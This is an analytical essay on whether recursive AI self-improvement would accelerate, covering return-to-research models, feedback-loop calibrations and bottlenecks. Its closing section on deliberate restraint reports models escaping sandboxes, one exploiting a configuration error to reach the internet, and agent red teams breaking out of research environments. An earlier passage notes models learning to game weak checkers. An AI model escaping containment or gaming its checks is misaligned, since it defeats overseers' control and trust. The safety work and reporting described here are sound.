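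Epoch AI's *AI 2030* (2025) estimates that AI developers' combined revenue is about tripling each year. If this continued, revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Epoch AI thinks that could justify the investment it projects, provided AI can automate a significant part of the economy's work.

Revenue could catch up with spending on chips if it grows faster. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much each year, spending on chips grows about 1.85-fold a year. If revenue triples each year, the ratio of spending to revenue falls by a factor of 1.6 a year. If spending started at ten times revenue, the two would be equal after nearly five years, and investors would have to cover the difference until then. If revenue grew only 2.2-fold a year, they would have to cover it for 13 years.

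### What is scarce for people and for machines

For people, the scarce resource is time, because working lives are limited and skilled jobs such as surgery take years to learn. A stored model keeps its skills for years without use, but running it takes chips, electricity and the capital to pay for both. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to limit the supply of compute.

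A shortage of electricity may not show up in the price of computing. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 costs about 6 cents an hour, so even tripling the price would add only about 12 cents to a $2 chip-hour. But a finished data centre that is still waiting for a grid connection produces nothing, however much its owner offers to pay for power.

When chips are short, it makes sense to rank jobs by value per chip-hour. Suppose a machine could save $100 of a lawyer's time using ten chip-hours, or $30 of a clerk's time using one. At $2 a chip-hour, both jobs are worth doing. If there aren't enough chips for both, the clerk's work comes first, because it saves $30 per chip-hour compared with $10. The lawyer may keep working because the chips save more money elsewhere.

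A developer can sell its models' labour or use it for research. At Kimi's price, an hour of output at human speed brings in about 6 cents. If a copy's research were worth even a dollar an hour, the developer would gain by turning customers away, as long as it could raise enough money to pay for the chips until the research paid off.

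## How to tell whether self-improvement would speed up or die away

A developer that turns customers away so its models can do AI research is relying on Good's 1965 argument that machines could design better machines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Better designers may not speed up self-improvement, because they may also face harder problems. Each generation of machines makes the easiest remaining improvements and leaves the harder ones to its successor. Suppose each generation does research twice as fast as the last. If each round of improvement requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, each round will take three quarters as long as the previous one. If each requires three times as much work, each round will take 50% longer, even though each machine is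 a better designer than the one that built it.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff left out this difficulty in a 1985 model, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the model, computers take over the research that makes them faster at a time when their speed doubles every two years. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now run twice as fast, the one after takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord objects that faster chips have needed more and more labour and money. If each doubling took one and a half times as much work as the last, speed would become infinite after eight years instead of four. If each took more than twice as much work, each doubling would take longer than the last.

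In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. He thought a gradual rise unlikely because progress would stall or accelerate sharply unless returns diminished at exactly the right rate. Most critics disputed the speed. Hanson, in whose model of machine labour the whole economy speeds up, instead disputed "local", the idea that one system would race ahead of everyone else.

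### Deriving the test

Economists describe this race between better researchers and harder problems with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and k is a constant. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the faster new improvements get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

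g = k R^λ A^(−β).

If effort stays fixed and β is 1, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles. Human-led progress has kept its pace only because effort has kept growing.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. (This assumes that whatever makes training cheaper also makes running the model cheaper.) The growth rate is then proportional to

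A^(λ−β),

which rises over time if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β is above 1.

That ratio is the return to research, and past data can reveal it without anyone having to know λ or β. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, R^λ must have grown exactly as fast as A^β, so

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes four months. If the return, λ, is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4 / (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months. If the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

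| Return to research | Four doublings take | Ten doublings take | The tenth alone takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 months | 23 months | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 16 months | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 22 months | 121 months | 26 months |

Yudkowsky was right that steady exponential growth requires a return of exactly 1. But progress that dies away can still produce large gains first. In the bottom row, algorithms become a thousand times as efficient in ten years. The three cases are also hard to tell apart early on, since the fastest reaches a sixteenfold gain only nine months before the slowest.

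The ratio λ/β determines whether progress speeds up, but the pace also depends on β. With a return of 1.2 and β = 0.5, the series adds up to 60 months instead of 31. The 31-month total requires λ to be 1.2, which would mean that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. If λ is at most 1, as Ord takes it to be, the total for a return of 1.2 is at least 37 months.

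Many AIs doing research in parallel could well have a low λ. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that adding agents and compute brings more loss and repetition, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but does much less to solve harder ones. The historical return already includes duplication among human researchers, so duplication among AIs would lower it only if copies of a model repeat one another's work more than people do. That seems likely, because identical copies tend to have the same ideas.

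Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, though. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

### Why nobody should expect infinity

In the model, a return of 1.2 makes algorithms infinitely efficient after 31 months. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects this to happen. An equation can describe the middle of a process well and fail at the end, just as exponential growth describes a population only until it becomes crowded.

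The example breaks down well before month 31, because its twentieth doubling would have to take nine days and its fortieth 13 hours. Suppose each doubling needs at least a month of research, training and testing. The first ten doublings would still take 23 months. After that, efficiency would double every month, so by month 31 it would be about 200,000 times its starting level. That gain is enormous but finite, and algorithms might reach a ceiling long before it.

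Ord proves a general version of this. If each round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into a given period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains get. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Halving the length each time, as in Solomonoff's model, is fast enough, but rounds of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shorten too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

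Ord thinks it's highly unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can get arbitrarily short. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new generation of lithography can take decades. The very short rounds improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements quickly.

An infinite value can also be an artefact of the measure. If a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but this only means that it is 100% reliable on those tasks.

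The equation describes growth in efficiency, and so in the amount of AI labour. Ord notes that developers could instead use the same research to make each model smarter, which might speed up progress further. The equation may therefore give a lower bound on how fast progress could be, as long as its estimate of the return is right.

It is more useful to ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up with human labour, compute and other outside inputs held fixed than whether capability would reach infinity. Cunningham and his co-authors call such continued speeding up "self-sustaining acceleration". They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to cause runaway progress. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement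 has begun.

### Estimates of the return to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the return above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are less sure in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They note that estimates for different areas of AI fall on both sides of 1, and attribute much of the disagreement to weak data.

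Researchers agree more about the return when human effort is held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson, and earlier work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, as evidence that algorithmic progress wouldn't sustain itself without growing effort. So β is above zero, but researchers disagree about whether AI labour could grow fast enough to make up for it.

In the discussion of *The AI explosion might never happen*, a reader draws a much bolder conclusion from Davidson's 2023 model, that going from full automation to superintelligence would probably take weeks, and very likely less than a year. That speed would require very fast first doublings or a return well above 1, and past data can't show that either would last.

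Both halves of the ratio are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect four sets of estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, becomes three times as efficient each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that the whole development process becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year, and Anson Ho (2026) estimates ten times. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find that pretraining becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year in small training runs and 2.5 times in the largest. The last column below assumes that research effort triples each year.

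| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5× | 20 months | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 8 months | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 7 months | 1.1 |
| Ho | 10× | 4 months | 2.1 |

The results in the table alone range from rapid decline to rapid acceleration. The top and bottom rows are hard to compare because a method that counts improvements to the whole process should also count all the effort behind them, and that effort may have more than tripled.

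Effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year. If efficiency triples in a year, the return is 1.6 if effort doubles and 1 if it triples. Counting experimental compute as effort would lower the estimate, since the stock of chips has grown faster than the staff.

The finding by Gundlach and colleagues points to another problem. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the part of AI progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. If many new algorithms help only in large training runs, they would help a developer much less once its compute had stopped growing, which is the case the test is about. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, and they might look for a different kind if their compute were fixed.

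### The strength of the whole loop

The simple test assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and follow the loop from efficiency to capability, from capability to research, and back to efficiency. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates by itself if

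return to research × effect of capability on effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

A weak link anywhere reduces the product. Excellent AI researchers would make little difference if better algorithms barely improved the next model.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate these links using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because both efficiency and effort appear to have tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15%. At that level, 0.065 points raise effort by 1%, which produces another 1% gain in efficiency.

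Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. No study measures this directly. The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

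ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It comes from the engineers' own judgement, in a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also measures how much faster people work, which affects only part of research. This suggests the loop is weaker than 0.56.

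Other assumptions would strengthen the case that self-improvement would speed up. With Ho's tenfold growth in efficiency, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If uplift had grown from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above even the original threshold. That split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

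So the result is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak on average, but poor evidence of how close its strength is to 1 today. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Acceleration that stays narrow or stops

A self-improvement loop that passes the test may improve only some abilities. The skills that help improve algorithms include coding and tuning, whose results a computer can check easily. Much of the economy depends on skills that are harder to check, and better algorithms may improve those less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output.

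Suppose the total feedback on algorithmic progress is 1.1, just above the threshold of 1, so algorithms improve faster and faster. Suppose also that each 1% gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.2%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so their progress slows down. Someone who tracked only benchmarks for coding and AI research would see an acceleration that barely showed up elsewhere. Narrow progress could still improve broad capabilities, for instance by producing a method that lets models learn efficiently on the job.

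An acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of the original, and no further improvement to it can cut the total below 50%. Progress is fast at first, but then depends on the other process. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If the code that runs on the chips already uses half their peak speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

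Money adds further loops. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for chips and data, which make the models better still. These loops can make up for a weak research loop, because their strengths add together. If a fraction b is the increase in a developer's budget from one extra ECI point, and two thirds of research spending goes on compute, the condition becomes

0.56 + 6.5b + (2/3) × 6.5b > 1.

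The middle term comes from buying more compute for training, and the last term comes from buying more compute for research. This holds if b is above about 4%, ignoring any gain from extra data.

A value of 4% per point is plausible even though revenue at AI companies has been tripling each year. Some of that growth would have happened without better models, as more customers took up the existing ones, and developers get most of their budgets from investors rather than from revenue. Buying chips also takes longer than changing code. For the economy as a whole, b is probably far smaller, because AI's measured contribution to output is still small.

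### Naam's estimate

The writer Ramez Naam uses the same model but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. On the figures used by Cunningham and colleagues, it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

Two changes to their calibration are enough to produce a gap of Naam's size. The first is to assume a lower uplift, since a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to twofold rather than fourfold. The second is to apply the uplift only to the labour part of research. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight in research, making people four times as productive raises total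 effort only by the cube root of four, or about 1.6-fold, though this depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

| Assumed uplift since early 2025 | Gain in effort per point | Strength of the loop | Must get stronger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, for all of research | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8× |
| Twofold, for all of research | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6× |
| Fourfold, for labour only | 3% | 0.19 | 5× |
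| Twofold, for labour only | 1.4% | 0.09 | 11× |

The lower rows seem to describe the recent past better, since nobody has shown that AI reduces the compute that experiments need. But the weight of one-third comes from a time when people did nearly all the research. If AI takes over more of the research, the weight rises and the same improvement in a model has a larger effect.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the effect of capability on effort, which shows how far AI's weight would have to rise. They multiply the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a measure of how well a better model substitutes for more copies of a worse one. Estimates of that measure from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, developers would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even spending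 the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough.

No developer publishes that share. It is probably still small, but it may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That pace can't last, because a share already above 1% can't grow 100-fold again, but an estimate based on the past two years could still soon be out of date.

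Naam accepts this point and says his conclusion should change with the data. He is right that full automation wouldn't remove diminishing returns, since β describes the problem and doesn't depend on who works on it. But automation could still change the outcome by increasing the research effort. A factor of 5 to 10 is a sensible estimate of today's gap, but we can't use it to predict how long the gap will last.

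### Delay in the loop

None of these conditions includes the time an improvement takes to come back as a better researcher. Mikhail Burtsev adds this delay in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / σ.

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and deployment, and σ is how much harder the next improvement has become. If a gain could raise productivity by 3%, 60% of that benefit remains, and research has become 1.5% harder, then R = aχ/σ = 3 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 1.2. When R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. This is close to the condition in Cunningham's model, which Burtsev reached independently.

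The delay τ doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the gains can grow. As a developer adds more and more research capacity, their growth rate approaches

ln R / τ.

With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, a gain can't double in less than 1.9 years, however many chips the developer has. Cutting the delay to one month reduces this minimum to 3.8 months. If the delay stayed at six months, R would have to rise to 3 to have the same effect. So if R is already above 1, a developer that speeds up testing and deployment could accelerate progress as much as one that builds far better AI researchers.

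Rapid progress is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop because, in Burtsev's basic model, adding chips or staff speeds up progress without changing R. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but critics whom Dean Ball cites in *Iron Makes Iron* replied that its spending on compute was growing even faster. A self-sustaining loop may also look like ordinary progress for years if R has only just passed 1.

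Burtsev simulates how long capability would take to reach 50% and 80% of the limit of current methods. Without feedback, it takes 24 years to reach 50% and 96 years to reach 80%. He chose the 24-year figure to match expert surveys, and he also assumed how strong the feedback would be.

| Strength of feedback | Halfway | 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 96 years |
| R always below 1 | 21 years | 74 years |
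| R slightly above 1 for a time | 13 years | 25 years |
| Strongest case | 4.5 years | 5 years |

The dates illustrate a pattern and aren't forecasts. Even feedback too weak to sustain itself brings the higher level 22 years sooner. In every case R falls below 1 near the limit, because the remaining improvements get too hard. A new method could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

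Ord expects a similar path. Progress would begin at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI shortened each cycle. Once the cycle couldn't shorten further, growth would settle at a faster but constant rate until capability approached its ceiling. He also warns that progress could be dangerous without accelerating indefinitely, since a single tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

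Burtsev's model is also relevant to Hanson's objection that the increase needn't be local. Developers copy one another's published methods, hire one another's staff and sometimes use one another's models. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number (R) of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined R is 1.1. An attempt to measure the loop inside one company, such as the calibration for Anthropic, could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

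## How to check for bottlenecks in automated AI research

AI won't speed up every part of research equally. If AI makes 90% of a project s times as fast and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that run on several processors. Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which go on waiting for chips. If everything else became instant, the project would still take ten days, so it can speed up at most tenfold.

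| Speed-up of the 90% | Speed-up of the project | Further gain from doubling the speed of the 90% again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 82% |
| 10× | 5.3× | 31% |
| 100× | 9.2× | 4% |

The last column matters most for self-improvement. As models get faster at their share of the work, each further gain speeds up research as a whole by less, so a self-improvement loop that sustains itself at first can later stop sustaining itself. But a tenfold limit on the overall speedup still allows ten years of progress in one year.

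The 10% has to be a share of the original time. After everything else speeds up tenfold, the project takes 19 days, and the ten days of waiting make up 53% of it. Measuring the share at that point gives a limit of 1.9, which is correct for any further speed-up but not for the total speed-up from the original time.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the work stays the same, but a team short of chips can plan its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. The argument over whether compute is a bottleneck is mostly about how much this can make up for the shortage.

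### Compute for experiments

Suppose the owner of the example fleet uses half of its chips to run AI researchers and the other half for their experiments. With 25,000 tokens of text per task, that gives 2.5 million human-speed researchers and 50,000 chips for experiments, so each researcher gets one chip for about half an hour a day. A thousand human researchers sharing the same 50,000 chips would have 50 each, all day.

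Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, which means that enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits total output. For a bicycle maker, frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, because extra frames are useless without wheels.

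The standard formula for research effort is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. The table keeps compute fixed and gives it a weight of two thirds, since salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
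|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 0.9 | 2.0× | 5.9× | 38× |
| 1 | 2.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 3.2× | 170× | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what acceleration requires in each case if AI replaces researchers and the stock of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the return to research only has to exceed 1, as in the simple test. If σ is exactly 1, the return has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, which is 3 in this example and higher than all the estimates collected earlier. If σ is below 1, endless acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

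They also tried to measure σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and analyzed them in two ways.

When they counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Each such experiment costs more as those models grow, even though each operation gets cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers as hard to substitute for each other as frames and wheels.

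The data are too weak to settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, so it never changes in these data. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the −0.10 badly wrong. The 2.58 could also be wrong, because companies were scaling up their compute rapidly throughout the period and might have done so whatever happened to wages.

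Tom Davidson argues that compute is more likely to slow an acceleration in its later stages than to prevent it. Most estimates of σ come from industries such as manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to AI research. Very capable researchers could design more informative experiments, stop unpromising runs early and test more ideas on small models. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. The row for an elasticity of 0.9 supports his point about timing, because compute sets a limit there only after research effort has grown 38-fold.

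Davidson's argument about better algorithms fails if experiments have to be close to the size of the latest model. An algorithm that makes experiments ten times as efficient also makes the next model's training ten times as efficient. If the developer uses that gain to train a more capable model, the same chips can run no more experiments near the new model's size than they could near the old one's. His case is therefore strongest if AI researchers get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress is faster in large runs, which suggests such predictions could be difficult.

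A developer could test for this bottleneck by giving some teams ten times as many agents and others ten times as many chips, then comparing how much each group improved training efficiency. If the extra agents helped little and the extra chips helped a lot, compute would be the limit. Outsiders could instead track how research budgets change as agents get cheaper. If agents and compute are complements, the share spent on agents should fall. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding models suggests that they are not complements, though it may only mean that the models had become good enough to use.

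### Many researchers at once

A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams achieve no more than one if they both make the same discovery. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, builds on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

The usual growth equation allows for some duplicated work but sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process several times.

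In his model, effective research effort equals the research inputs available or the amount that current "parallelization technology" can put to use, whichever is smaller. This technology includes anything that helps researchers divide work and combine the results, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates teams of agents.

Trammell doesn't estimate how fast the capacity to use AI researchers grows. Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI researchers and can use all of them. Their number doubles every four months, while the capacity to use them doubles every year. After two years, the developer will have 640,000 researchers but useful work for only 40,000, so research effort will have grown fourfold instead of 64-fold.

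A return to research above 1 is necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on how fast the capacity to use researchers grows. If that capacity grows at least as fast as research effort, the conventional result holds. If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

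Part of the limit comes from experiments whose steps have to happen in order, as in a training run, and the rest comes from coordination. A million researchers need a million useful things to do, and they have to learn from one another's results. Copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching to them. But the copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make their models more varied than a human team, and Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

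In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people get more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects models that manage other models to hit the same bottleneck. He may be right, but how many tasks a person can think of in a day is weak evidence of how many a model could, because a model can run around the clock and be copied.

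Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could also compare groups that use the same total number of agent-hours, such as 1,000 agents for a day and 100 agents for ten days. If the smaller group gets much further, progress is limited by how much of the work agents can do in parallel. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that limit is rising.

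### Research judgement

Most tests of AI agents' research ability use problems that a program can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that is harder to score. They took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it started with.

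For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper and scored it from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The two agents were good at engineering. They repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They were much worse at choosing what to investigate. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

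Both agents spent less than half of their model budgets, so bigger budgets probably wouldn't have helped. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, so it had little left to develop the best one. It didn't make a novel contribution either.

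Two papers are a very small sample, since agents that could succeed on half of all such questions would fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and developers have released stronger models since the study. The study is good evidence that these agents were much better at engineering than at choosing what to do, but weak evidence about how long that gap will last.

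It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of judgement. A developer might get far by letting agents improve one measurable quantity after another. Lambert thinks this is too narrow, because the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with better test scores isn't always more useful. He compares the excitement about automated AI researchers to the excitement about AutoML when he was a doctoral student. AutoML aimed to automate the design of models, but it never changed his job. The comparison is weak, since AutoML relied on narrow techniques for choosing architectures and settings, while agents can write new code and read the literature.

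To find out whether judgement is the bottleneck, a lab could have an experienced researcher choose the direction for some agents and let the others choose their own. If a few hours of the researcher's advice improved the results more than a tenfold increase in compute did, judgement would be the bottleneck.

### Checking the results

Models could learn better judgement through reinforcement learning if something could reliably score it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which surveys 1,250 papers, finds that self-improvement works best where checking is most reliable. It ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable and a model's opinion of its own work as the least. With a poor checker, a model can learn to get higher scores without getting better, or train on its own mistakes until its output deteriorates.

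Some of this pattern may come from what researchers can measure, because improvement is easier to demonstrate when answers are easy to check. The survey's sample is also skewed towards recent papers, with 74% from 2026, and developers publish only part of their internal work. But experience with synthetic data fits the same pattern.

The Kirgis study gives some evidence that AI reviewers could become useful checkers. The AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, though they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. Since both papers they reviewed were bad, the study can't show whether they recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. Testing them on a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers would answer that. A developer could then train agents on the reviewers' scores. If those scores rose while human experts saw no improvement, checking would be the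 bottleneck.

### Deliberate restraint

Developers can also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy.

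OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access from those environments.

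Together the two pauses lasted 25 days. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, that is about a tenth of a doubling, and the real loss was probably smaller because other research could continue. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI says the September pause hurt it competitively, but the article gives no figure.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing down but considers stopping infeasible and undesirable.

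Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants legislation requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Burtsev's formula for delay in the loop implies that a fixed wait like this has little effect now but would have a much larger one if the research cycle became very short. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month delay, an extra 14 days raises the minimum doubling time only from 1.9 years to about two. If the delay fell to one month, the same 14 days would raise the minimum from 3.8 months to 5.5, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would raise it to between 11 and 15 months.

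Critics consider the measures too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

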